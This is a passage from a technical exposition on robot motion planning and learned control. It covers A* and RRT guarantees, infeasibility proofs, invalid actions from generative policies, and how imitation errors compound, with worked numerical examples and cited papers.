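In practice the bound is usually loose. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (Holte, Majadas and colleagues, 2019) reports results for weighted A* on 568 problems from planning competitions, with six heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the heuristics, at least half of the solutions were optimal and three quarters cost less than 15% above the optimum, even at a weight of 16. The sample leans toward easier problems because it includes only those that weighted A* solved with every heuristic and weight within 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory. In three other domains, including vehicle routing, most solutions were not optimal at weights of 2 or more.

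A user can also get a better bound after the search finishes, because the smallest unweighted g + h among the open nodes cannot exceed the optimal cost. In the example, B is still open with 5 + 3 = 8, so the returned path costs at most 10/8 = 1.25 times the optimum. This bound is exact here, while the weight alone guarantees only a factor of 2.

### What a grid leaves out

To use A* on a robot, an engineer first has to turn continuous space into a graph. Planners describe the robot by its configuration, the list of numbers that fixes where every part of it is. For a six-joint arm, these are the six joint angles, so each posture is a point in a six-dimensional space. The usual graph is a grid of such points, with neighbours linked wherever the robot can move from one to the other without a collision.

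A point-sized robot moves in a square with sides of length 1. The grid points are 0.1 apart, and each is linked to the points left, right, above and below it. A vertical wall crosses the square, with a gap between heights 0.42 and 0.48. The horizontal links at heights 0.4 and 0.5 both hit the wall, so A* correctly reports that the grid contains no path to the other side, although the robot could drive through the gap at height 0.45.

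Halving the spacing adds a row of points at 0.45, and A* then finds the gap. A planner that keeps refining its grid is resolution complete. LaValle's *Notions of completeness* defines this to mean that the planner finds a solution in finite time if one exists but may run forever if none does.

The computation needed to refine a grid grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In *Grid resolution issues*, LaValle gives the example of a ten-dimensional space, where two points per axis make 1,024 points in all. Doubling the resolution gives more than a million, and doubling it again gives about a billion.

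A*'s guarantee of a shortest path also covers only paths along the grid. If the grid has only horizontal and vertical links, the shortest grid path between opposite corners of the unit square has length 2, however fine the grid is, while the straight line has length 1.41.

Some planners are complete in continuous space, but Karaman and Frazzoli (2011) explain in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* that these are too slow for practical use. They also explain that even a basic version of the motion planning problem is PSPACE-hard, so probably no algorithm can solve every case efficiently.

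### How RRT grows a tree

RRT avoids the grid by sampling. The tree begins as a single vertex at the start, and the planner repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random configuration.
2. Find the vertex of the tree nearest to it.
3. Move from that vertex straight toward the sample, by at most a fixed step length.
4. If the motion is free of collisions, add its endpoint to the tree.

Once a vertex lies in the goal region, the branch that leads to it is a path.

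LaValle and Kuffner only sketched a completeness proof in their early analysis of RRT. Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues gave a full proof in *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation* (2018). They assume that some path to the goal has positive clearance, meaning it stays at least a distance δ from every obstacle. They cover this path with a chain of small balls and show that the tree is very likely to grow along the chain.

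Suppose that the path has length 1 and clearance 0.1, and that the step length and the radius of the goal region are also at least 0.1. The balls have a fifth of that radius, 0.02, and their centres are 0.02 apart along the path. Once the tree has a vertex in one ball, any sample that lands in the next ball joins the tree:

- The vertex is within 0.02 of its ball's centre, the next centre is 0.02 further on, and the sample is within 0.02 of that. So the vertex is at most 0.06 from the sample.
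- Some other vertex may be nearer to the sample, and RRT will then extend the tree from that one. It too is at most 0.06 from the sample. The sample is at most 0.04 from the first ball's centre, so the nearest vertex is at most 0.1 from that centre.
- The sample and its nearest vertex therefore both lie within 0.1 of a point on the path, where there are no obstacles. The straight line between them is free, and it is short enough for RRT to cover in one step.

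The tree starts in the first ball and needs at most 50 such successes to reach the goal. In a unit square, each sample lands in the next ball with probability π × 0.02², or about 0.00126. The expected number of samples is therefore at most 50/0.00126, or about 40,000. With 80,000 samples, the chance of fewer than 50 successes is below one in ten million. In general, the probability of failure after k samples is at most a·e^(−bk), where a and b are positive constants that depend on the problem.

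Halving the clearance (with a step length and goal region to match) doubles the number of balls and halves their radius. In d dimensions this multiplies the bound by 2^(d+1), which is 8 in the plane and 128 for a six-joint arm.

| Dimensions | Expected samples at most, clearance 0.1 | Expected samples at most, clearance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 320,000 |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 24 million |
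| 6 | 150 billion | 19 trillion |

Real runs usually need far fewer samples, because the tree can reach the goal by any route and does not have to follow the chain of balls. The theorem therefore gives little help in deciding how long to run the planner. To use the bound, an engineer would also have to know the clearance of a path that the planner has not found yet. LaValle calls the rate of convergence the most relevant information about such a planner, and says it is usually very hard to establish.

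A related planner, the probabilistic roadmap (PRM), samples many configurations in advance and links nearby ones into a graph. *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP* (2024) computes how many samples are enough for PRM to find a path of a given clearance with high probability. For planar problems with a single narrow passage, the estimate was within two to three orders of magnitude of the number needed, and it was looser in higher dimensions.

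The assumption of positive clearance is essential. Karaman and Frazzoli point out that if the only way through is a gap exactly as wide as the robot, any sampling-based planner succeeds with probability zero unless its sampling is tailored to that problem.

Small changes to an algorithm can also destroy its guarantee. In RRT, each new vertex connects to its nearest neighbour in the tree. Karaman and Frazzoli prove that if a PRM likewise connects each sample only to its nearest neighbour, its probability of failure tends to one as samples are added, because the graph breaks up into many small, disconnected pieces.

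### RRT* and the best path

Probabilistic completeness does not guarantee a good path. Karaman and Frazzoli prove that, under mild conditions, the cost of RRT's best path almost surely converges to a value above the optimum, so more computing time will not make the path optimal. RRT never revises a connection, so a detour that enters the tree early stays there.

RRT* adds two steps to RRT whenever a new vertex joins the tree. First, it connects the new vertex to whichever vertex within a certain radius gives the lowest-cost path from the start. Then it reroutes any of the other vertices in that radius through the new one if doing so lowers the cost of reaching them. The radius shrinks as the tree grows, fast enough to limit how many connections the planner must test but slowly enough to keep the ones it needs to improve the path.

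With a suitable radius, the cost of the best path converges to the optimum with probability one, a property called asymptotic optimality. The original proof uses another chain of balls along a near-optimal path and requires samples to land in them in the right order. *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT* (2019) found and corrected a logical gap in that proof.

Asymptotic optimality alone doesn't limit how long the path can be when the planner stops. *Effective Sampling for Robot Motion Planning Through the Lens of Lattices* (2025) uses a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. Given a clearance δ and tolerance ε, a PRM with a suitable finite set of sample points and connection radius returns a path at most 1 + ε times as long as the shortest path with clearance δ, if one exists. If the PRM finds no path, then no path with that clearance exists.

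### Robots that cannot move in straight lines

RRT as described so far assumes that the robot can move straight from one configuration to another, but a car cannot slide sideways, and a drone moving at speed cannot stop instantly. For such systems, the planner can choose an action and a duration, simulate the motion from the nearest vertex, and add the resulting state to the tree.

Whether this is probabilistically complete depends on how the planner chooses the action and its duration. A common version uses a fixed duration and picks the action whose end state is closest to the sample. In 2014, Kunz and Stilman constructed a system for which this version never finds a solution, although one exists. Kleinbort and colleagues explain that the tree can reach only some of the states that the robot can reach, however many samples the planner draws.

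Other planners for systems with dynamics connect states by curves, and the type of curve can matter just as much. *Completeness of Randomized Kinodynamic Planners with State-based Steering* (2015) describes an RRT that quickly finds a solution using one type of curve but can never find one using standard Bézier curves.

Kleinbort and colleagues proved completeness for the version of RRT that draws both the action and its duration at random. They assume that some valid trajectory stays at least a fixed positive distance from obstacles and can be divided into segments with a constant action in each. They also assume that the plant's equations are Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in state or action changes the motion only slightly.

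Their first proof contained an error. It again used balls of equal size, and one step required 2δ/5 to be greater than e^(Kτ)·δ, where τ is a short duration and K measures how fast nearby trajectories can separate. This is impossible because e^(Kτ) is never less than 1. The step needed the tree to end up closer to the path than it started, but under these assumptions deviations can grow. *Corrections to "Probabilistic Completeness of RRT for Geometric and Kinodynamic Planning With Forward Propagation"* (Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues, 2023) repaired the proof by using balls of increasing size, and the theorem still holds. The 2018 paper left several other versions open, including one that combines a random duration with the best action.

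### Proving that no path exists

If there is no path, RRT keeps sampling until someone stops it, and a timeout doesn't show whether a path exists. A robot that plans whole tasks needs to know this. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) explains that an impossible motion calls for a different task plan, which often means moving an obstacle. If a box blocks every way of reaching a cup, the robot should move the box first, but if a path exists and the planner hasn't found it yet, the planner should keep searching.

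Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, define an infeasibility proof as a closed surface in configuration space that separates the start from the goal and lies entirely inside the obstacle region. Any path would have to cross the surface and so collide with something. Their program looks for one while an ordinary PRM looks for a path:

1. It divides the PRM's samples into those connected to the goal (or the start) and all the others, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The boundary between the two classes is the candidate surface.
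2. It breaks the surface into small pieces and checks them for collisions.
3. If it finds a point where the robot would be free, the surface has a hole. The program passes the point back to the PRM and retrains the classifier.

Given enough time, the combination returns either a path or a proof that none exists. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, it averaged 8 and 22 seconds in two scenes with five-joint arms, and just under a minute in two scenes with six-joint arms. The program checks closely spaced points rather than the whole surface, so it could miss a small enough hole.

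In *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) trace the boundaries of the obstacles directly, which also shows which objects are in the way. Their method took 3 to 7 seconds for arms with four joints and 1.4 to 4.4 minutes for arms with five, but ran out of memory with six. If the resolution is too coarse, the method can close off a narrow passage and wrongly certify that a solvable problem is impossible. Rath and colleagues had no exact answer to check the test scenes against, so they treated a scene as infeasible if a PRM had failed to solve it in 30 minutes.

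Li and Dantam note that an older method gives a stronger guarantee, but only in three dimensions or fewer. It builds its barrier from balls that provably lie inside the obstacle region, so its proofs do not depend on a resolution setting.

### The map and the collision checker

All these results assume that the map is accurate. If a glass door is missing from it, A* can return an optimal path that goes through the glass. If somebody moves a chair after the robot has planned its route, the theorem still applies to the room as it was before.

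RRT also relies on a collision checker, a program that decides whether a proposed motion avoids obstacles. Karaman and Frazzoli call their planners sound because every motion in the graph has passed this check. Many checkers test only a series of points along the motion. If the points are 0.02 apart and a wall is 0.01 thick, a motion straight through the wall has about a 50% chance of passing the check. RRT tries many motions, and if ten of them cross the wall at random offsets, the checker has about a one in a thousand chance of catching them all. So drawing more samples makes the planner more likely to return a path through the wall.

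The robot will not follow the path exactly either. If its controller can only keep it within 0.1 of the plan, as in the tube MPC example, the path needs a clearance of more than 0.1. Engineers often ensure this by enlarging the obstacles on the map before planning, which makes the paths safer but can close a gap that the robot could have used. A program that tries to prove that no path exists must instead make the obstacles or the robot slightly too small, so that any passage blocked on the map is also blocked in reality.

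## When must a generative action model produce invalid actions?

A* and RRT return only motions that the map or a collision checker allows. A generative policy turns a noise sample into an action without this check, so some of its actions may hit an obstacle or exceed a joint limit. Soh and Lim call these action hallucinations and prove that, for some tasks, one common design of generative policy must produce them, however much data its developers collect.

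The proof covers policies that compute an action π(s, z) from the state s and a noise vector z, where the action varies continuously with z. Flow-matching policies and most diffusion policies are of this kind. If a diffusion policy adds fresh noise at every step, z includes all of that noise. The noise usually comes from a normal distribution, so a continuous path connects any two noise vectors, and the policy could draw any vector along it.

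Soh and Lim also assume that the policy knows the state perfectly. Real policies have to infer it from camera images, and mistakes in that inference can cause further invalid actions.

### Two ways around a pillar

Suppose a robot is about to pass a pillar. The action a is the sideways position at which it passes, in metres from the pillar's centre, and the robot collides if a is between −0.5 and 0.5. One noise vector makes the policy output a = −1, so the robot passes on the left, and another makes it output a = 1, so the robot passes on the right.

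As the noise vector moves gradually from the first to the second, the action changes from −1 to 1 without jumping, so it takes every value in between, including 0, which is the middle of the pillar. The argument also works for actions made up of many numbers, because any continuous path between two separate groups of valid actions has to leave the valid set.

The robot also hits the pillar at a = 0.01, so noise vectors close to the bad one cause collisions too. Together they fill a region, and a normal distribution gives every such region a positive probability, even though the chance of drawing any exact vector is zero. Training can shrink the region but can't remove it as long as the policy sometimes passes on each side.

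### How often the policy must fail

Let W be half the width of the gap between the valid groups, which is 0.5 for the pillar. Let L be the fastest rate at which the action can change as the noise changes. To cross a gap of 2W, the noise has to move by at least 2W/L, so the bad region has a minimum thickness. Soh and Lim combine this with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the least probability that can lie within a given distance of a set. With ε = W/L, and p₁, …, p_M for the probabilities of M valid groups, the probability H of an invalid action satisfies

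H ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + ε) − pᵢ]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This version requires the rate limit L to hold for all noise. If it holds only within some radius of zero, each pᵢ counts only noise inside that radius, and the bound falls by the probability of drawing noise outside it.

For two equally likely groups, the inequality simplifies to H ≥ 2Φ(ε) − 1, the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −ε and ε. At least about 8% of samples are invalid at ε = 0.1, and at least about 0.8% at ε = 0.01.

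The minimum share of invalid actions rises with the number of groups, reaching about 12% for four equally likely groups at ε = 0.1. A policy can lower this minimum by responding more sharply to the noise, which raises L, or by rarely using some of the groups. If it passes the pillar on the right only 1% of the time, the minimum at ε = 0.1 falls from 8% to about 0.7%. If it never passes on the right, the minimum falls to zero, but the policy no longer reproduces the variety in its demonstrations.

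Soh and Lim tested the prediction on two-dimensional actions, with the valid actions in parallel strips. They trained small flow-matching and diffusion networks and drew a million samples for each configuration. The share of invalid samples could rise roughly in proportion to the number of strips, and it also rose with W/L. They estimated L from about 2,000 noise samples, which could miss the steepest point, so the experiment supports the trend more than the exact bound.

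### What the denoising steps do

The number of denoising steps affects how sharply a policy's action can change with its noise. Suppose demonstrators pass the pillar at exactly −1 or 1, equally often, and a flow-matching network has learned its training objective perfectly. At pure noise, neither side is more likely, so the best prediction points to the average demonstration, 0. A one-step policy therefore hits the pillar every time. With two steps, the first leaves the sample slightly to one side, and the second pushes it further that way.

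Working through the flow-matching equations for this case gives:

| Denoising steps | Rate of change of the action near zero noise | Invalid actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% |
| 4 | 11 | 4% |
| 10 | about 4,500 | 0.01% |

Extra steps help real networks less than they would help a perfect one, because real networks learn from a limited number of demonstrations and are usually smoother. *VFP* (Zhai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a flow-matching policy in a simulated obstacle course that learned the mean action over all the demonstrations.

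Other trained policies do separate the routes, though not cleanly. *MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) ran a flow-matching policy 1,000 times on a simulated navigation task with four routes to the goal. The policy took each route between 188 and 267 times and failed 61 times. The noise that led to each route clustered in its own region, but neighbouring regions overlapped considerably. Some of the failures may have had causes other than this overlap.

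### Contact tasks

Valid actions can also be hard to generate when they all belong to one group. To grasp a mug from the side, a gripper can approach from any direction and at a range of heights, but the direction and height together determine its position, tilt and heading. Soh and Lim describe such a grasp with seven numbers, so the valid grasps lie within a small tolerance δ of a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space.

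Call the dimension of the space d and the dimension of the surface k. For small tolerances, Soh and Lim prove that

success probability ≤ C · δ^(d−k) · (the highest probability density near the surface)

where C depends only on the surface. For the mug, d − k = 5. Halving the tolerance makes the target region 2⁵ = 32 times smaller, so to keep the bound from falling, the policy has to concentrate its actions 32 times as densely.

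A policy can avoid invalid actions by compressing its noise, so that a large region of noise maps to a tiny region of actions, or by folding it, so that many separate regions of noise map to the same actions. A policy that does neither will produce some invalid actions. In theory, a flow-matching policy can't fold its noise because each of its steps is reversible, so it has to compress it.

Compressing the noise in one step requires an extremely uneven map, which is hard to train. Many mild steps can achieve the same compression. For example, ten steps that each halve the distance to the surface reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The minimum number of steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. If no step may shrink any direction by more than half, making the mug's tolerance ten times tighter adds about 2.4 steps to the minimum.

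In Soh and Lim's simulation of the mug task, both flow-matching and diffusion policies missed far more often as the tolerance tightened. When the policies used more steps, each step had to compress the noise less.

An engineer can also avoid the problem. The policy could output only the direction and height of the grasp, and a formula could compute the other numbers. Alternatively, a controller with touch sensors could make the final correction.

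*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that precision matters in practice, but also that a policy may not need many steps. It compared flow-matching policies with regression policies, which use the same networks but output a single action without noise. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of the 28 benchmarks, and these required high precision. On one of these, hanging up a tool, the flow policies succeeded 78% of the time and the regression policies 58%.

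Pan and colleagues then built a two-step policy that essentially matched nine-step flow policies. It uses noise in training but none at run time, so it has nothing to compress and Soh and Lim's limit doesn't apply. Its success suggests that refining an action in stages helps for reasons besides gradual compression. Pan and colleagues think it helps because it keeps actions plausible when the robot encounters unfamiliar observations.

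### Long tasks

Even a small chance of error per step can make failure likely over a long task. Soh and Lim count a step as successful if the action is valid and the goal is still reachable in the steps that remain. Let γ be the highest probability of such a step from any state where success is still possible. The probability of completing a task of T steps is then at most γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, this upper bound is about 37%. For a 90% chance of completing the same task, γ must be at least 0.99895, which allows at most about one failure in 950 steps.

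These failures are the ones the robot can't recover from. If it drops a cup but has time to pick it up again, the step counts as a success because the goal is still reachable. The 37% therefore applies to a robot that makes a mistake it can't recover from in at least 1% of its steps. Imitation errors can also make later errors more likely, as the next section explains.

A policy that commits to action chunks of ten movements makes only ten decisions in a task of 100 movements. But each decision is harder, because all ten movements have to stay within the tolerance. Valid chunks are also more likely to form separate groups. A robot some distance from the pillar can safely move a centimetre in any direction, but a chunk that carries it past the pillar has to go left or right. With a 95% chance of success per chunk, the robot finishes 60% of the time, compared with 37% for single movements that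 each succeed 99% of the time. If the chance per chunk falls below about 90.4%, the single movements do better. Many developers compromise by having the policy predict a long chunk but carry out only the beginning before replanning.

### Do trained policies use more than one group?

The pillar argument doesn't apply to a policy that always passes on the same side. Pan and colleagues looked for multiple groups of actions in states where such groups seemed most likely. In Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, they placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where left and right are equally good. Every sampled trajectory went to the same side. They also replaced each randomly sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should cause many failures if the policy sometimes goes left and sometimes right. Success on Push-T fell only from 97% to 95%, and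 in two other tasks it fell by two and four percentage points.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. They found that demonstrations in standard simulation benchmarks rarely contain clearly different actions for the same observation, and that regression policies remained competitive. They also proved, much as Soh and Lim did, that a policy covering many separate groups of actions must either respond very sharply to noise or produce some invalid actions between the groups. Their tests on simulated navigation and a physical robot supported this.

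The limit is therefore real, but success rates on the usual benchmarks are a poor measure of it. It matters most to developers who want a robot to keep several ways of doing a task, for example because a person may later block one of them.

### Choosing a group with a discrete switch

Soh and Lim suggest that a policy should first make a discrete choice, such as "left" or "right", and then generate the details with a continuous model. Because the choice jumps from one value to the other, no noise sample has to produce an action that heads into the pillar. The policy can still choose a blocked side.

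*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy of this kind. It sorts the demonstrated action chunks into a small number of types. At run time, a classifier picks the most likely type for the current observation, and a generative model adjusts the details. Because the classifier always picks the most likely type, the policy doesn't cover several groups in the same state. On 18 simulated tasks, it succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the best other method. Lei and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the robot no longer switching back and forth between types, and we can't tell from success rates alone whether the policy also produced fewer invalid actions.

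A mixture of experts, which is a network with several specialised parts and a router that selects which ones to use, can also separate the groups. Zhai and colleagues combined one with a learned variable that represents the choice of route and an extra training term that matches the policy's actions to the demonstrations. The success rate in simulation was 49% higher, in relative terms, than that of standard flow policies, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. If the router blends the experts' outputs smoothly instead of picking one, the action still varies continuously with the noise and the pillar argument applies. Some mixtures aren't designed to separate alternative routes. The one in *PAMAE* (2026) assigns experts to successive phases of a task, such as reaching and then grasping.

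*Hybrid Diffusion for Simultaneous Symbolic and Continuous Planning* (2025) describes a model that generates a discrete plan and a continuous trajectory together. Soh and Lim cite it, along with Zhai and colleagues' policy, as suggestive support for their remedy.

A discrete choice helps only if the network acts on it. Ma and colleagues gave a flow-matching policy a label for the desired route as an extra input. On three tasks with a real robot, it followed the label only 41% of the time on average, and in two of the tasks it never carried out one of the two requested behaviours. Their method, MOSS, draws the noise for each route from a separate normal distribution. It followed the request 84% of the time. It also completed the task 85% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy with labels. Normal distributions are unbounded, so a sample can still land between two routes, but this becomes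 rare when the distributions are far apart. Developers also have to define the routes before training.

Models that output actions as tokens, as RT-2 does, make only discrete choices, so the pillar argument doesn't apply to them either. But sampling can still produce an invalid action, because these models usually give every token some probability. Tokens also limit precision. If 256 tokens cover a range of one metre, each covers about 4 millimetres, and rounding can shift the gripper's position by up to 2 millimetres.

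### The same limit in classical control

A policy that uses no noise can still have the pillar problem, because its action usually varies continuously with the state. If it steers the robot left of the pillar from a start far to the left, and right of the pillar from a start far to the right, then it must steer the robot toward the pillar from some position in between.

Classical feedback has a similar limit. Suppose a controller must turn a wheel to a target angle by setting the wheel's speed. Near the point opposite the target, it should turn the wheel clockwise from one side and anticlockwise from the other. If the speed varies continuously with the angle, it must be zero at some angle in between, and a wheel that starts there never moves.

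In 2000, Sanjay Bhat and Dennis Bernstein proved that no continuous feedback can stabilise the orientation of a freely rotating body from every starting state. More generally, continuous feedback can stabilise a system from every starting state only if the state space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a single point. This is because a controller that brought every state to the target would shrink the space in this way. A flat plane is contractible, but a circle and a plane with a pillar in it are not. In *Dynamic Global Feedback Stabilization* (2024), Belabbas and Ko prove that the condition also applies to controllers with memory. The LQR theorem is consistent with this condition because the state space of a linear plant is contractible.

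The consequences are usually milder for a controller than for a generative policy. A good controller can limit stalling to one exact starting angle of the wheel. A random start has zero probability of landing on that angle, and the slightest push frees the wheel. A generative policy that may pass a pillar on either side has a positive probability of hitting it every time it chooses a side.

Control engineers also use a discrete switch as a remedy. *Attitude Control of Rigid Bodies* (2022) surveys controllers that store the direction of rotation as a binary variable and change it only after the state has passed the switching point by a set margin. Without the margin, measurement noise near that point could make the controller reverse direction repeatedly. A wider margin protects better against noise, but the body sometimes rotates the longer way round.

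Generative policies can also switch to an incompatible strategy from one action chunk to the next. *SEAM* (2026) explains that this can happen even when the observation has barely changed, because a policy usually draws fresh noise for each chunk. A robot that has started to pass the pillar on the left may then try to pass it on the right.

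## What happens to small imitation errors once a learned policy is in the loop?

Suppose a policy's actions are all valid and differ only slightly from the demonstrator's. Each difference moves the robot to a slightly different state, and the policy chooses its next action from there. After enough steps, the robot may reach states the demonstrator never visited, where the policy's errors can be much larger. Roboticists call this compounding error. A low training loss doesn't rule it out, because the loss is measured only on states in the demonstrations.

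### An early bound for exact copies

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how much imitation errors can add to the total cost of a task. Suppose that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and that in the demonstrator's states, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε. The policy sees the same states as the demonstrator until its first mistake, after which it could incur the full cost at every remaining step. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, and it adds a cost of at most H, the number of steps. The extra cost over the whole task is therefore at most εH². With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this bound is 10, and doubling H quadruples it.

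This bound suits models that choose among a limited set of tokens, because they can match the demonstrator exactly most of the time. A motor command is a continuous number, and a policy that outputs −0.899 instead of −0.900 has made a mistake by this definition. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n with n examples but still almost never matches the demonstrator exactly. In that case ε is 1, so the bound is uninformative.

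### Small errors on the example plant

With continuous actions, the size of each error matters, and so does the way the plant responds to it. Take the small plant from before, dx/dt = 2x + u, and let the demonstrator use the LQR law u = −5x. Suppose that the policy's action differs from this by at most d in every state. The closed loop is then

dx/dt = −3x + e, with e between −d and d

The right-hand side is negative when x is above d/3 and positive when x is below −d/3. So as long as the motor doesn't saturate, the state approaches the interval between −d/3 and d/3 and stays there once inside. If every action is off by at most 0.03, a state that starts within 0.01 of the target stays within 0.01, however long the task lasts.

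Training can't provide such a bound, because it limits the error only where there are data. A skilled demonstrator keeps the state close to the target, so suppose all the data lie within 0.001 of it. A policy that learns u = −x instead of u = −5x is then wrong by at most 0.004 on the data. If that limit held everywhere, the state would settle within about 0.0013 of the target. But the error grows with distance, and the closed loop is dx/dt = x. Starting at 0.001, the state passes 0.5 after 6.2 seconds, after which no controller can bring it back.

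The effect of small imitation errors depends on the policy's slope, which is how much its action changes when the state changes. This plant needs a slope steeper than −2. A better demonstrator can make the policy harder to learn because it keeps the plant in a narrower range of states, and data from a narrow range provide little information about the slope.

### Feedback can destabilise a stable plant

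The small plant is unstable without control, but an imitator can cause the same trouble on a stable one. Consider a plant that moves in steps:

x⁺ = 0.5x + u

A learned policy can destabilize a system that is stable without control. For example, the system x⁺ = 0.5x + u halves any deviation at each step when u = 0. If a policy learns u = 0.6x from data bunched around zero, the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 1.1x, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.12 in 50 steps.

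A learner could try to pick a policy that fits the demonstrations and also stabilises the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on some plants, no learner can do this reliably from demonstrations alone. They assume the following:

- The plant is deterministic and smooth. The effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both without control and under the demonstrator's control.
- The demonstrator is also deterministic and smooth, and the recordings contain no noise.
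- The learner doesn't know the plant's equations. It can't try out its policy or ask for more demonstrations.
- The learned policy is "simple". It uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness is the same in every state.

They construct a family of tasks in which a learner with n demonstrations can reach a training error of about εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. For every learner that produces simple policies, at least one task in the family has an expected error in operation of at least

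C · min{1.05^H · εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

C is a constant, L limits the slope of the policy's average action, and M limits its curvature. The second term caps the growth, but below that cap, a 100-step task multiplies the error by about 130. If εₙ falls in proportion to 1/n, each additional 100 steps then requires about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep this lower bound from rising.

The result holds however the learner uses the data. It covers both behaviour cloning, which fits the demonstrated actions, and reinforcement learning from recorded data, even when the learner knows the cost function.

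### Two plants that look the same in the data

The proof uses two plants, each with two state variables, x₁ and x₂. With one choice of its parameter, the first variable follows

Plant 1: x₁⁺ = 1.25x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁
Plant 2: x₁⁺ = −0.9375x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁

Near the target, the demonstrations contain only states with x₁ = 0. In these states both plants move the same way, and both demonstrators apply u₁ = −0.375x₂ to keep x₁ at zero. The learner therefore can't distinguish the two plants.

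Plant 1 is stable without control, despite the factor of 1.25, because x₁ also affects x₂, which then pushes x₁ back. Copying the demonstrator's action cancels that push. Near the target, a smooth policy that fits the data is approximately

u₁ = a·x₁ − 0.375x₂

so each step multiplies x₁ by 1.25 + a on plant 1 and by −0.9375 + a on plant 2. Plant 1 is stable only if a lies between −2.25 and −0.25, and plant 2 only if a lies between −0.0625 and 1.9375. No value works for both. Even with the best compromise, x₁ grows by about 9% per step. Doing nothing would stabilise either plant, but it would not imitate the demonstrator.

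Something must also push x₁ away from zero. In the construction, half of the runs start in a separate region, where the demonstrator's first action brings the state exactly to zero. That action is a complicated function of the starting state, and the learner can only approximate this function. The small error leaves x₁ slightly off zero, and no demonstration shows how to correct that.

This is a worst-case result, and a particular robot may be nothing like these plants. It also depends on the learner not knowing the plant's equations, because a learner that knew them could consider only policies that make the closed loop stable in the same strong sense. For such policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error in operation is at most a fixed multiple of training error, for tasks of any length.

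For plants that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger lower bound. The error can double at every step, even if the policy is random, abrupt or able to remember the whole run. But the proof needs at least 43 state variables for a task of 100 steps, so it doesn't apply to the small plant. In slides for a talk, they say that unstable plants are common in aeronautics but less so in robotic manipulation.

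### Policies that escape the bound

A policy can escape the first lower bound by breaking any one of the conditions for being simple. To illustrate this, Simchowitz and colleagues use a plant that follows either x⁺ = 1.2x + u or x⁺ = −1.2x + u, where the learner doesn't know which. No rule of the form u = kx stabilises both versions, but several other rules do:

- **Alternating:** The policy uses −1.2x on odd steps and 1.2x on even steps. A wrong guess multiplies the state by 2.4, but the next guess is right and sends it to zero.
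- **Random:** The policy picks one of the two actions by a coin flip at each step. After ten steps, the chance that every guess has been wrong is about one in a thousand, though in that case the state has grown more than 6,000-fold.
- **Abrupt:** The policy divides the states into bands by their distance from zero and changes its guess from one band to the next. Wrong guesses push the state into a band where the guess is right.

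The randomness in a diffusion policy can depend on the state, and action chunks make a policy depend on more than the current state. To test whether these properties help, Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version of their hard plant. They trained small networks on 8,192 demonstrations and ran them for up to 32 steps, with five training runs per method and 16 starts for each.

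In an experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues, ordinary behaviour cloning became worse in operation as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Diffusion policies did better, and better still with chunks of four or eight actions. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these didn't accumulate, and over the longer runs random actions did better than every learned policy. The plant was designed to be hard for imitators, so the experiment doesn't show how often real robots have the same problem.

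### Action chunks on stable plants

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices avoid exponential growth. One is to carry out actions in chunks, and the other is to add noise while recording demonstrations. Their results match the two lower bounds:

| Plant | Policy and demonstrations | Growth of the error with task length H |
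|---|---|---|
| Stable without control | Simple policy, clean demonstrations | Can reach 1.05^H |
| Stable without control | Long enough chunks, clean demonstrations | None |
| Stable only under the demonstrator's control | Any policy, clean demonstrations | Can reach 2^H |
| Stable only under the demonstrator's control | Smooth policy, half of the demonstrations noisy | At most proportional to H |

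Chunks help on a stable plant because the robot doesn't react to its own deviation until the chunk ends, so the deviation has time to shrink. In the earlier example, the plant is x⁺ = 0.5x + u and the faulty policy is u = 0.6x. The policy would work on a different plant, x⁺ = −0.5x + u, where each step would reduce the deviation to a tenth of its size. If the policy predicts a chunk as though it were controlling that plant, its planned actions are 0.6x, 0.06x, 0.006x and 0.0006x, where x is the deviation at the start. On the real plant, these actions take the deviation to 1.1x, 0.61x, 0.31x and then 0.16x. If the policy instead chooses a new action at every step, the deviation grows to 1.46x after four steps.

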